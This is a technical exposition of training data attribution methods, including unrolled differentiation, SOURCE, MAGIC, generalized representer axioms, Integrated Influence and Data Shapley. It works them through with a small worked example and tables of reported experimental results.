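| Factor | Credits after 2 steps | Credits after 10 steps | Limit |
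|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.156, 0.156, 0.906 | −0.250, −0.250, 3.500 | None |
| 7/8 | 0.141, 0.141, 0.844 | −0.237, −0.237, 1.973 | −1/2, −1/2, 5/2 |
| 1/2 | 0.094, 0.094, 0.656 | −0.121, −0.121, 0.628 | −1/8, −1/8, 5/8 |

All three rules add up the same pushes and differ only in how much of an early push they treat as remaining at the end of training. After one step, they would all give the same result.

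The last rule is *unrolled differentiation*. To derive it for any model, give example z_i extra weight w throughout training and differentiate each step with respect to w. Let r_m be the rate at which the parameters after m steps change with w. At w = 0,

r_{m+1} = (I − η_m H_m) r_m − η_m ∇ℓ_i(θ_m),

where H_m is the Hessian of the training loss at that step and r₀ = 0. The example's score is ∇f · r at the end of training. Replacing the Hessian with the penalty's curvature alone gives the middle rule. Replacing it with zero comes close to path contributions, though these also use the target function's gradient at each step instead of only its final value. The two are identical in the three-point example because that gradient is always 1.

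Unrolled differentiation does not assume that training converged. Suppose training stops after two steps, at t = 9/8. The method gives an example labelled 1 a score of 3/32, which means the example pushed the prediction up. Running the same two steps without that example gives t = 65/64, so its actual effect is 9/8 − 65/64 = 7/64. The ordinary influence score, which describes the minimum that training never reached, has the opposite sign.

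A derivative computed through every training step can still miss what happens when an example's weight falls to zero. In the two-parameter model that illustrated the warm-start gap, training to convergence fits the second example exactly whenever its weight is positive. The derivative is therefore zero, although retraining without the example lowers the model's prediction for it from 3 to 1.

The practical difficulty is the Hessian, which changes at every step. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, including it slowed one version of the method, *HYDRA* (2021), by a factor of about 1,000, and the fast version of *HYDRA* leaves it out. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, found that an accurate Hessian matters for predicting the results of retraining, so leaving it out makes those predictions less accurate. As far as they knew,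 nobody had performed exact unrolling on a network with more than 300,000 parameters.

### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues propose SOURCE, an approximation that needs less compute. It divides training into a few segments, such as early, middle and late, and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each.

Consider one direction in parameter space with curvature σ, and a segment of m steps of size η. A push made at the start of the segment shrinks by a factor of 1 − ησ at every later step. The pushes from all m steps therefore add up to the example's average gradient times

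η [1 + (1 − ησ) + ... + (1 − ησ)^(m−1)] = [1 − (1 − ησ)^m] / σ.

SOURCE replaces (1 − ησ)^m with e^(−ησm), a close approximation when the steps are small. In directions where the loss curves sharply, this term vanishes and the factor is 1/σ, as in an influence function. In nearly flat directions, the factor is close to ηm, which is what adding up the path contributions would give. Credit from earlier segments shrinks by another e^(−ησm) in each later segment, so an early example's influence fades in sharply curved directions but not in flat ones.

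The factor behaves much like 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηm), so SOURCE with a single segment is approximately an influence function with damping λ. This gives a principled way to set the damping, which researchers usually tune by hand. For example, λ would be 0.1 for a run of 1,000 steps of size 0.01.

In the experiments, SOURCE used six checkpoints in three segments and took about six times as much computation as influence functions with the same EK-FAC approximation. A version that averages the parameters within each segment takes about three times as much. Bae, Lin and colleagues tested networks with 560,000 to 120 million parameters. They retrained each network on random subsets of its data, usually half the examples, and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs.

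SOURCE had the highest correlation on every task when each method used a single trained model. Averaging the scores over ten models helped most methods, and SOURCE still had the highest correlation on all tasks except one CIFAR-10 classifier. For the removal of a single example, the correlations of all the methods dropped sharply.

SOURCE had the clearest advantage in settings where influence functions lack justification. In networks trained for only three passes through partly corrupted data, TracIn outperformed influence functions, and SOURCE outperformed both. Another test trained networks on one dataset and then a second, such as digits at several angles followed by digits at a new angle, and asked which examples from the first stage affected the final model. Influence functions cannot separate the stages, so the comparison pooled the data for them. SOURCE with one trained model usually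 beat the other methods even when they averaged over ten models.

### MAGIC

SOURCE still approximates the derivative. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute it exactly, apart from rounding error, for networks with up to two billion parameters, although in the largest network they trained only a small set of added parameters.

The recursion for r runs forwards and needs a separate vector for every training example, while MAGIC scores all the examples in one backward pass. It starts with the gradient of the target function at the end of training. At each step, it records how the weight on each example affected that step, then passes the gradient back through the step. In the three-point model stopped after two steps, an example labelled 1 receives 1/32 for the last step. Going back through that step halves the gradient, so the first step adds half of 1/8, which gives a total of 3/32,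 as before.

MAGIC works backwards through training. Saving the complete state of training at every step would take too much memory, so it saves a few states and recomputes the rest as needed. For T steps, this requires the equivalent of T + T log T training steps and memory for about log T states.

Ilyas and Engstrom also changed the question to how a particular model would have turned out on different data, with the same initial parameters and data order. Fixing these removes the random part of the difference between two ordinary trainings, which no attribution method could predict, so the answer depends on the data alone. A method that answered this question perfectly would also predict the average over many runs, because one could repeat the calculation for many random seeds.

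To test MAGIC, its developers removed random sets of training examples, retrained the model, and compared the test losses with MAGIC's predictions. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, where existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also the right size. The two main competitors, EK-FAC and TRAK (which compares compressed gradients), were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's correlations fell as more data was removed, up to 20%, because a straight-line extrapolation becomes less accurate further from the original dataset.

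These results suggest that influence functions have performed poorly in deep learning more because researchers computed the derivative badly than because derivatives are uninformative. The comparison favours MAGIC somewhat, since its competitors weren't designed to predict the outcome of one particular run. But the gap is very large, and a method that couldn't extrapolate from small changes in weight would not have reached 0.96.

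The computation MAGIC needs grows with the number of outputs to be explained, because each one takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. Explaining a single CIFAR-10 test image took 15 minutes on one processor, and the competing methods were 20 to 100 times slower. Explaining a thousand images would take as much computation as thousands of training runs, while the computation needed by the competing methods would barely change. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to recover the scores for many test inputs together.

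MAGIC also requires training to be *smooth*, meaning a small change in the weights on the data causes only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training routines aren't smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out the effect of the data used in those steps. That could be a serious omission for anyone interested in early training. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applies MAGIC to the period in which a model acquires a capability.

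### Treating training as random

Fixing the random seed makes prediction easier, but someone who plans to retrain a model usually cares about the average result or how much results might vary. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. An example's influence is then how removing it changes that distribution, which might mean shifting the average output, changing the variance between runs, or altering the shape in some other way.

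An example can matter in one of these senses and hardly at all in another. In a small regression task, removing one training point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing a different point had only a modest effect on the average but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also used influence functions to choose handwritten digits whose removal should reduce the variance of a classifier's output while barely changing its average, and retraining confirmed this.

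Mlodozeniec and colleagues blame this randomness for the failure of attribution methods to predict leave-one-out retraining. They call the methods "not broken, just noisy" and show that common ones can approximate the distribution of retrained models well. The noise can't explain the whole failure, though, because Bae, Ng and colleagues found large gaps that came from damping and unfinished training.

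They also prove that unrolled differentiation approaches the influence function formula as training continues, without assuming a convex loss. In the three-point example, the credits under the factor of 1/2 approached the influence scores for the same reason. The general theorem requires that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, that the run converges quickly enough to a local minimum, and that the example's gradient has no component in directions where the loss is flat. The limit is then the influence function plus a part that lies in the flat directions and depends on the history of the run.

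For a network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 0.9 late in training, and was higher with smaller steps. The part in the flat directions contributed very little to the predicted changes in output. One small regression network is weak evidence that the flat directions are harmless in general, particularly since large networks have so many of them. The theorem also doesn't cover models whose training stops early.

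A second argument doesn't depend on the details of gradient descent. It assumes that the final parameters follow a distribution much like the one Kreer and colleagues used, in which models with lower loss are more probable. When nearly all the probability lies close to the lowest loss, moving every sampled model by its own influence function closely approximates the distribution that would result from slightly reducing the example's weight.

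### How accurate the methods are in practice

Most formulas for following a training run assume plain gradient descent, but engineers train nearly all large models with the AdamW optimiser. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a different step size for each parameter. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this mismatch between optimisers is the most important way the formulas misdescribe training.

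The mismatch is awkward to correct because of how AdamW computes its updates. In plain gradient descent, leaving an example out of one step just removes its gradient from the update. In AdamW, it also changes the running averages, which affect every later step, and the scaling makes the update a nonlinear function of the gradient. Deng and colleagues derived a version of unrolled differentiation that tracks the averages along with the parameters. To test it, they left one example out of one training step, kept everything else the same, and compared the actual change in loss with the score. The table gives some of the rank correlations between the two.

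| Model and data | Step size | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

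The AdamW formula was better in every case, but the step size often mattered just as much. Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation. Each step adds some error, larger steps add more, and the errors accumulate until the end of training. Scores for examples used early in a long run are therefore the least reliable, even though those examples are the main reason for following the run.

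Deng and colleagues give a formula that estimates the size of this error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error. They also found that, for choosing good training data, looking only a few steps ahead often works as well as tracing effects to the end of the run, or better.

These correlations are mostly well below those reported for MAGIC, but the tests differ. MAGIC predicted the effect of removing 1% of the data, in training routines that its designers had made smooth. The effects of single examples in single steps are far smaller and harder to rank.

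A high score can also reflect the size of a gradient more than its relevance to the target. In reinforcement learning, a language model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a task, known as rollouts. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tested whether attribution methods could find the rollouts that taught a model a particular behaviour. The methods picked out the right training steps about four to five times as often as chance, but so did a control that measured only the size of the gradient. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned a lot, but had not shown which rollouts taught it the behaviour.

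## One formula that covers several methods

Influence functions, representer points and TracIn are derived differently, but each gives a score that is the product of a number reflecting how badly the model fits the training example and a measure of how similar the training and test inputs are. Yeh, Taly and colleagues showed this in 2022 by factoring the three formulas with the chain rule.

Tsai and colleagues reached the same structure by starting instead from *axioms*, properties that contributions ought to have, and working out which formulas satisfy them. They call the resulting class of methods *generalized representers*.

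### The axioms

The axioms are about how much each training example contributes to the model's output on any input, including the training inputs. The table gives these contributions for an invented model with three training examples.

| Contribution of | To the output for z₁ | To the output for z₂ | To the output for z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| z₂ | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| z₃ | 6 | 3 | 12 |
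| Sum | 16 | 14 | 16 |

*Efficiency* requires the contributions to sum to the output, so this model must output 16, 14 and 16 for the three training inputs.

*Self-explanation* means that if an example contributes nothing to its own output, it contributes nothing to any other output. If the 8 in the table were 0, the 6 and the 2 in the same row would also have to be 0.

*Symmetric zero* applies to two examples that each contribute to their own output. If the first contributes nothing to the second's output, the second must also contribute nothing to the first's. In a spam filter that only counts words, two emails with no words in common would contribute nothing to each other's output.

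*Symmetric cycle* requires that multiplying the contributions around a loop of examples gives the same result in both directions. Going from z₁ to z₂ to z₃ and back to z₁ gives 3 × 2 × 6 = 36, and going from z₁ to z₃ to z₂ and back to z₁ gives 2 × 3 × 6 = 36. A loop of two examples always satisfies the axiom, so it only restricts loops of three or more.

*Continuity* rules out sudden jumps. As a test input approaches the input of z₂, the contribution of z₁ must approach 3.

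*Irreducibility* requires the determinant of the table to be at least zero for any selection of training examples. For z₁ and z₂, the determinant is 4 × 8 − 3 × 6 = 14. If two examples each contributed 1 to their own output and 2 to the other's, it would be 1 − 4 = −3, which violates the axiom. Tsai and colleagues say that continuity and irreducibility are mainly technical conditions that make the similarity a proper kernel.

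### Why the contributions must be products

Their theorem leaves out efficiency. It says that contributions satisfy the other five axioms exactly when

contribution of z_i to the output on x = α_i K(x_i, x),

where K is a continuous kernel and the weight α_i doesn't depend on the test input.

The proof relies mainly on the cycle axiom. Suppose the product form holds, and divide z₂'s contribution to z₁'s output by z₁'s contribution to z₂'s output. A kernel is symmetric, so the similarity cancels and leaves z₂'s weight divided by z₁'s. In the table, this ratio is 6/3 for z₂ and z₁, and the corresponding ratio for z₃ and z₁ is 6/2. If z₁ has a weight of 1, z₂ must therefore have a weight of 2 and z₃ a weight of 3.

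We haven't yet compared z₂ with z₃ directly. Doing so gives a ratio of 3/2, which agrees with these weights, as the cycle axiom guarantees. If z₃ contributed 2 instead of 3 to the output for z₂, the direct comparison would give z₂ and z₃ equal weights, and no set of weights would fit all three pairs.

Dividing each row by its weight gives a symmetric matrix of similarities with rows (4, 3, 2), (3, 4, 1) and (2, 1, 4). In a larger dataset, two examples may be linked only through a chain of others, and the cycle axiom ensures that every chain gives the same weights. Symmetric zero ensures that if one side of a ratio is zero, the other is too. An example that contributes nothing to its own output gets a weight of zero.

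The theorem needs a small correction because it allows negative weights. For a single example, irreducibility requires the contribution to its own output to be at least zero. In the three-point example, an example labelled 1 has a representer contribution of −1/2 to its own prediction, so representer points have the product form but violate the axiom. Applying the determinant condition to the similarities instead of the contributions would remove the conflict.

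### How the known methods fit

Let g_i again be the derivative of an example's loss with respect to the model's output, and ∇y the gradient of that output. When the target function is the output, the influence function has the weight −g_i and the kernel ∇y(x_i) · H⁻¹∇y(x). This kernel is valid only if H has no negative curvature, since otherwise an input could have a negative similarity to itself. The damped Gauss–Newton Hessian has no negative curvature. Representer points have the weight −g_i/c and a kernel that compares last-layer features.

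If the target function is a test loss instead, Yeh, Taly and colleagues include a third factor, the derivative of the test loss with respect to the output. For influence functions, this factor is the same for every training example, so it changes the scale and possibly the sign of the scores but not their relative sizes.

TracIn doesn't quite fit the formula, because its tangent kernel changes between checkpoints. Tsai and colleagues describe it as an extension of their framework to several kernels. Summing over checkpoints can break the self-explanation axiom. Suppose an example raises its own output by 2 early in training and lowers it by 2 later, so its total contribution to itself is zero. It could still contribute 2 to the output for a test input that resembled it only during the early period.

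### When the contributions add up

Having the product form doesn't make the contributions sum to the output. In the three-point example, five different sets of numbers have this form.

| Method | Weight | Similarity | Contributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence score | Residual | 1/4 | −1/8, −1/8, 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 4/3 of residual | 1/4 | −1/6, −1/6, 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Representer contribution | Residual | 1 | −1/2, −1/2, 5/2 | 3/2 |
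| Label share | Label | 1/4 | 1/4, 1/4, 1 | 3/2 |
| Equal split | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 |

Only the last three sum to the prediction. The influence scores and the label shares use the same similarity, so their sums differ only because their weights differ.

Efficiency can hold only if the model is in the *span* of the kernel functions, which means that some weighted sum of K(x₁, x), ..., K(x_n, x) equals the model's output for every x. This condition can fail for a word-counting spam filter trained without weight decay. If a word appears in no training email, its parameter keeps its random starting value, so the output for a test email containing that word includes an amount that no training example can account for. Tsai and colleagues think the condition is usually met. Where it isn't, they suggest using the closest function in the span, so that the contributions sum to roughly the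 right total.

The equal split satisfies all six axioms even though it ignores the labels, because none of the axioms involves the labels or what would happen if the data changed. The axioms restrict the form of an explanation but don't determine which explanation to use. Wei and colleagues unify gradient-based methods as approximations to further training, so the scores can at least be checked against what that training does.

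### Three ways to choose the weights

Once someone has chosen a kernel, they still need weights. Tsai and colleagues offer three ways to get them.

One approach is to fit a *surrogate*, a kernel machine trained with a penalty to imitate the model's outputs, and use the surrogate's representer values. These values are proportional to the derivatives of the surrogate's loss. The representer point method does this when it refits the last layer, and it has the same drawback of ignoring the labels.

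Influence functions use the derivatives of the model's own loss, −g_i, which is quicker. Tsai and colleagues justify this as an approximation to the surrogate weights, since a surrogate should be close to the model and a large network's outputs are usually close to the labels. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because when the surrogate, the model's outputs and the labels are all close, both sets of derivatives are near zero but can still rank the examples quite differently.

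The third option is to *track* the weights during training. Whenever training uses an example, this method adds the example's loss derivatives, multiplied by the step size, to a running total for that example. This gives credit to examples that the model later fits perfectly. The method needs only these totals, whereas TracIn needs stored checkpoints.

Tracking combines the whole history of the derivatives with a single kernel, usually the one at the end of training. In the earlier path kernel example, the loss derivative went from −4 to −1, and one test input resembled the training example only in the first half of training. The path contribution for that input was 4, but tracking gives (4 + 1) × 0 = 0. Tracked weights restore the product form, but if the kernel changes during training, the contributions may not add up to the change in the output.

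### The removal experiments

Tsai and colleagues compared these choices on small convolutional networks, each trained to separate two classes. The image networks separated the digit 1 from the digit 5 or aeroplanes from cars, and the text networks separated toxic comments from harmless ones or world news from sport. Each class had 5,000 to 6,000 training examples. The image networks had about 95,000 parameters. The text networks had 1.6 million, over 90% of them in the layer that represents words.

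For each test example, Tsai and colleagues removed the training examples with the most negative contributions, up to 10% of the data, and retrained. The test example's prediction score should rise if the method chose well. They averaged the rise over several removal sizes and over 500 test cases for images or 2,000 for text. They counted 11,000 retrainings in the image experiments, which is why the networks were small.

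The table shows the average rises, where higher is better. The 95% margins of error are between 0.1 and 0.5. "Final tangent kernel" means the tangent kernel of the trained network, and an asterisk marks results that use only the last layer because the full Hessian was too demanding to compute.

| Weights and kernel | Digits | Photographs | Comments | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | −0.50 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
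| Representer points | 2.51 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Influence functions | 2.56 | 3.02 | 0.26* | 0.75* |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 4.20 | 2.84 | 1.59 | 2.18 |
| Surrogate, final tangent kernel | 1.88 | 2.27 | – | – |
| Loss derivative, final tangent kernel | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Tracked, final tangent kernel | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Tracked, last-layer features | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
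| Tracked, influence function kernel | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42* | 0.92* |

When the final tangent kernel was held fixed, tracked weights did best on every dataset, and surrogate weights did worst on the two datasets where they were feasible. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the derivatives become less informative once the loss flattens out, which fits the earlier results on finding mislabelled images.

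Influence functions did barely better than random removal on the comments. The restriction to the last layer, which Tsai and colleagues suggest is to blame, can't be the whole explanation, because tracked weights scored 1.34 on the comments with plain last-layer features but 0.42 with the influence function kernel on the same layer. The main difference between the two is the inverse Hessian, which Tsai and colleagues estimated by random sampling. Either the estimate was poor or the inverse Hessian itself hurt the ranking. Representer points improved from 0.37 to 1.34 with tracked weights in place of their usual ones, so much of their weakness on text came from the weights.

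Tsai and colleagues conclude that tracked weights with the influence function kernel match TracIn and beat the other methods. This fairly summarizes the image results, but on both text datasets that combination scored less than half as high as TracIn. The final tangent kernel with tracked weights was more dependable.

### Judging shares by removal

Yeh, Taly and colleagues defend removal tests on practical grounds. They mainly want to find examples to remove or change to correct a wrong prediction, which may take more than one example. Removing groups also partly answers the objection about near-copies raised in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, because if a method ranks the copies together, the test can remove them all at once.

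The test is poorly suited to methods meant to give shares, though, because it uses only the order of the contributions. Multiplying them all by ten would make the total ten times too large without changing the test result. The test can also give a reasonable division a low score. The label shares in the three-point example are all positive, so they identify no examples whose removal would raise the prediction, although removing either example labelled 1 does raise it. The success of tracked weights is good evidence that they find harmful examples, but it isn't a reason to pay people according to those weights.

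### Examples that fit perfectly

Tsai and colleagues justify the self-explanation axiom by arguing that if an example's label has no impact on the prediction for its own input, it should have no impact on other predictions. This seems right when the label truly has no impact. But with the labels 1, 2 and 5, influence functions and representer points give the middle example no credit because the model fits it perfectly, even though changing its label would change the prediction.

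Yang and colleagues note that influence functions have this problem with any loss whose gradient vanishes when the prediction equals the label, not only squared error. This is a good objection to weighting by the residual, but the axiom doesn't require that choice. Weighting by the label gives the middle example a contribution of 1/2, and so do tracked weights if training converges. Both sets of contributions have the product form in this model and satisfy the self-explanation axiom.

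## Dividing the output from a baseline: integrated influence and Shapley values

Suppose a spam filter gives a new email a 90% probability of being spam, and we want to divide that result among the training emails. Any complete division needs a baseline, which is the dataset or model we measure the change from. The training emails account for 40 percentage points if the baseline is a filter that outputs 50% for every email, but for all 90 if it outputs 0%.

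Path contributions are measured relative to the untrained model. The label shares in the three-point example, 1/4, 1/4 and 1, are measured relative to a model trained on labels of 0. Yang and colleagues argue that many attribution methods have no explicit baseline, which makes it hard to answer questions such as why a model predicted A instead of B. Their method, Integrated Influence, requires the user to choose a baseline.

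### Moving the labels

Integrated Influence keeps every training input and changes only the labels. It starts each example with a baseline label b_i, gradually moves all the labels to their real values, and adds up how much each label's movement changes the target function.

Let s run from 0 to 1, and let y_i(s) be the label of example z_i at point s, so that y_i(0) = b_i and y_i(1) is the real label. Let θ(s) be the parameters that minimise the training loss with those labels. The gradient of the training loss is zero at every point on the path, so we can differentiate it with respect to s, much as in the derivation of the influence function:

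θ′(s) = −H⁻¹ [J₁ y₁′(s) + ... + J_n y_n′(s)].

Here J_i is the derivative of the example's loss gradient with respect to its label. Multiplying by the target function's gradient gives the rate at which the target function changes, as a sum with one term per example. Adding up each example's term along the path gives

contribution of z_i = −∫₀¹ ∇f · H⁻¹ J_i y_i′(s) ds,

where ∇f, H and J_i all take their values at θ(s). The contributions sum exactly to the target function of the trained model minus that of the baseline model.

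In the three-point example, with the prediction as the target, ∇f is 1, H is 4 and J_i is −1 throughout, so example i contributes (y_i − b_i)/4. The table shows these contributions for two baselines.

| Baseline labels | Baseline model's prediction | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| All 3/2 | 9/8 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

The first row contains the label shares. In the second row, the baseline labels are the trained model's own predictions, and the contributions are the influence scores. These scores sum to 3/8, the difference between the original model's prediction (3/2) and the baseline model's (9/8).

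The contributions can also depend on the path the labels take from the baseline to their real values. For example, suppose the target is half the squared error on a test input labelled 2, and it falls from 2 to 0.125 as the training labels move from zero to their real values. If all three labels move together at a steady rate, their contributions are −0.3125, −0.3125 and −1.25. If the third label moves first and the other two then move together, the contributions are −0.1875, −0.1875 and −1.5. Both sets sum to −1.875, but the third example gets more credit when its label moves first because the error is still large. Yang and colleagues use the straight path, on which all the labels move together.

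### The hidden baseline of influence functions

Yang and colleagues prove that the match between the second row and the influence scores holds more generally. If ∇f and H stay constant along the path, they can be moved outside the integral. The remaining integral equals the training example's loss gradient with its real label minus its loss gradient with the baseline label. When the baseline label makes the second gradient zero, the result is the influence function. For squared error, that label is the model's own prediction.

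In general, ∇f and H change along the path, so an influence function, which uses only their values at the trained model, is a one-step approximation to the integral. The approximation is exact in the three-point example because the prediction depends linearly on the labels.

The hidden baseline also helps explain why influence scores sum to zero without weight decay. A model trained with squared error on its own predictions already fits them perfectly, so its parameters can stay the same. The baseline model is then the trained model itself, so the scores divide an output difference of zero.

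This baseline also explains why an example that the model fits perfectly gets zero influence, a result Yang and colleagues object to. With the labels 1, 2 and 5, the middle example's baseline label equals its real one, so the label never changes. If all the baseline labels are set to zero instead, the example's influence is 1/2.

The 1/2 is how much the prediction would fall if the example stayed in the dataset but its label became 0. Removing the example would leave the prediction at 2, so zero is the correct answer to a question about removing one example. Because neighbouring examples support the prediction jointly, it is also worth studying the removal of groups.

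### Choosing a baseline by unlearning

Yang and colleagues want baseline labels that lack the information relevant to the test input but otherwise stay close to the real ones. They avoid constant or shuffled labels, which contain no useful information, because these produce a very different model, making the path longer and the approximation errors larger.

To find them, they borrow from *machine unlearning*, which normally means removing the influence of particular data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. They adjust the trained parameters to minimise

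λ × (training loss) − (test loss),

which makes the model do worse on the test input while still fitting the training data reasonably well. The adjusted model's predictions for the training inputs become the baseline labels. In practice, a few passes through the data are enough.

The setting λ strongly affects the division. In the three-point example, the test loss is half the squared error on a test input labelled 2, and the contributions are to the prediction. Unlearning gives these baselines.

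| λ | Baseline labels | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 4/3 | −1/12 | −1/12 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Very large | 3/2 | −1/8 | −1/8 | 5/8 | 3/8 |

Changing one setting can move the first example's share from positive to zero to negative, and in the limit the method recovers the influence scores. Yang and colleagues set it to 1 for linear regression and 0.5 for digit classification, but gave no rule for choosing it. The baseline also differs between test inputs. That suits explaining why the model got a particular input right, but it would be awkward for royalties because every output would have its own baseline.

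### Approximating the path

Computing the integral exactly would require a trained model at every point on the path. Yang and colleagues instead use K points, and at each one they multiply the formula's terms by the change in the label since the previous point. The contributions therefore add up only approximately to the true total. In the three-point example, with zero baseline labels and the squared error as the target, the true total is −1.875, while the contributions sum to −0.75 with K = 1 and −1.763 with K = 10.

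Using even K points would require training K − 1 extra models. Yang and colleagues instead start at the trained model and work backwards, updating it briefly for each new set of labels and assuming that each update reaches the minimum. They also compress the Hessian into far fewer dimensions.

A classifier's label is a list of probabilities, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Labels between these values can produce very large gradients, so Yang and colleagues keep only the entry for the correct class. With cross-entropy, an example whose entry is 0.9 has exactly 0.9 times its ordinary loss. In classification, the method therefore in effect starts each example at a weight below 1 and raises it to 1, which is closer to partly removing the example than to changing its label.

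### Tests of Integrated Influence

Yang and colleagues tested the scores by retraining on 5,000 random subsets of the data. They added up the scores of the examples in each subset, then computed the rank correlation between these totals and the retrained models' losses. The first test used linear regression with 100 examples and 10 features.

| Noise in training labels | Noise in test labels | Integrated Influence | Influence functions | TracIn |
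|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.815 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.744 | 0.634 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.768 | 0.423 | 0.405 |

The last row is surprising, because linear regression meets all the assumptions behind influence functions. The result probably arises from using the squared error as the target. The influence function uses only the slope of the squared error, which is close to zero when the model's prediction is close to the test label. Integrated Influence instead averages the slope along a path that starts from a worse prediction.

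In a small network trained on 5,000 handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.164 for Integrated Influence, 0.138 for TracIn and 0.104 for influence functions. None of these correlations is high enough to be much use for predicting the result of retraining. Integrated Influence was also slightly better than the other methods at finding mislabelled images. The unlearning baseline wasn't feasible there, so Yang and colleagues gave each image its own baseline by taking one step that increased the loss on that image.

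The case for using the method to divide an output is stronger than the case for using it to predict the effect of removing training examples. The experiments tested only the predictions, and no retraining experiment could show which baseline is right.

### Data Shapley

The *Shapley value* divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in game theory in 1953, and *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) applied it to training data. The participants are the training examples, and the proceeds V(S) are the performance of a model trained on a subset S of them. The baseline is the performance with no training data.

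Ghorbani and Zou set three conditions for a fair valuation:

- An example that never changes the performance, whichever subset it joins, gets zero.
- Two examples that always make the same difference get the same value.
- If the performance is a sum of separate scores, such as one per test input, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score.

They claim that only the Shapley value, up to a constant multiple, satisfies these conditions, but leave-one-out effects satisfy all three. Leave-one-out effects lack efficiency, and adding it as a fourth condition singles out the Shapley value. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) lists all four conditions and classes the leave-one-out effect as a *semivalue*, a member of the family that results from relaxing efficiency.

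If training examples arrive one at a time and we train a new model after each arrival, we can credit each example with the change it causes in the output. An example's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every possible order of arrival.

In the three-point example, let V be the prediction. With no data, only the weight decay remains, so the model predicts 0. A model trained on k of the examples predicts the sum of their labels divided by k + 1.

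| Order of arrival | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁, z₂, z₃ | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 |
| z₁, z₃, z₂ | 1/2 | −1/6 | 7/6 |
| z₂, z₁, z₃ | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| z₂, z₃, z₁ | −1/6 | 1/2 | 7/6 |
| z₃, z₁, z₂ | −1/3 | −1/6 | 2 |
| z₃, z₂, z₁ | −1/6 | −1/3 | 2 |
| Average | 1/12 | 1/12 | 4/3 |

Every row sums to 3/2, so the averages do too. Adding the first example moves the prediction towards its label of 1, so it raises the prediction from 0 to 1/2 when added alone but lowers it from 2 to 5/3 when added after the third. Its value is small and positive because the increases slightly outweigh the decreases.

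These values differ from the label shares, although both divide 3/2 starting from 0, because they treat absent examples differently. If an absent example counted as having a label of 0, adding it would contribute a quarter of its label in any order, and the Shapley values would be 1/4, 1/4 and 1. Data Shapley instead leaves the example out, so the average has a smaller denominator. With the labels 1, 2 and 5, the middle example gets 7/18, although removing it from the full dataset doesn't change the output.

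The Shapley value also gives credit to both of the musicians with similar styles. Suppose a music generator earns 100 dollars with either musician's catalogue or both, and nothing with neither. Each musician has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 50 dollars. However, a musician could increase their share by submitting the same catalogue twice under different names. They would then hold two of the three equivalent copies and get about 67 dollars.

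### What it costs and what it finds

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires training a model on every subset of the data. Three examples have 8 subsets, and 30 have over a billion. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders of the examples and average each example's contribution over them. They also stop each order early, once performance is close to that of a model trained on the full dataset, and assign zero to the remaining examples. For neural networks, they offer a version that takes less compute. It makes a single pass through the data, taking one gradient step per example, and credits each example with the change in performance after its step.

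They tested whether the values could help find label errors in three datasets. In one, they flipped the labels of 600 out of 3,000 emails. The other two each contained 1,000 images, 100 of them with wrong labels. Checking the lowest-valued examples first found the errors sooner than checking examples in order of their leave-one-out effect, which was little better than checking at random in two of the three datasets.

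The participants can also be groups of examples. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for a model that predicts colon cancer, and Nottingham's value was noticeably negative. Age was the strongest predictor in the full population, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients didn't differ significantly. Ghorbani and Zou suggest that such unusual data explain the negative value. If so, the value reflects a mismatch between Nottingham's patients and the test population, not necessarily errors in its records.

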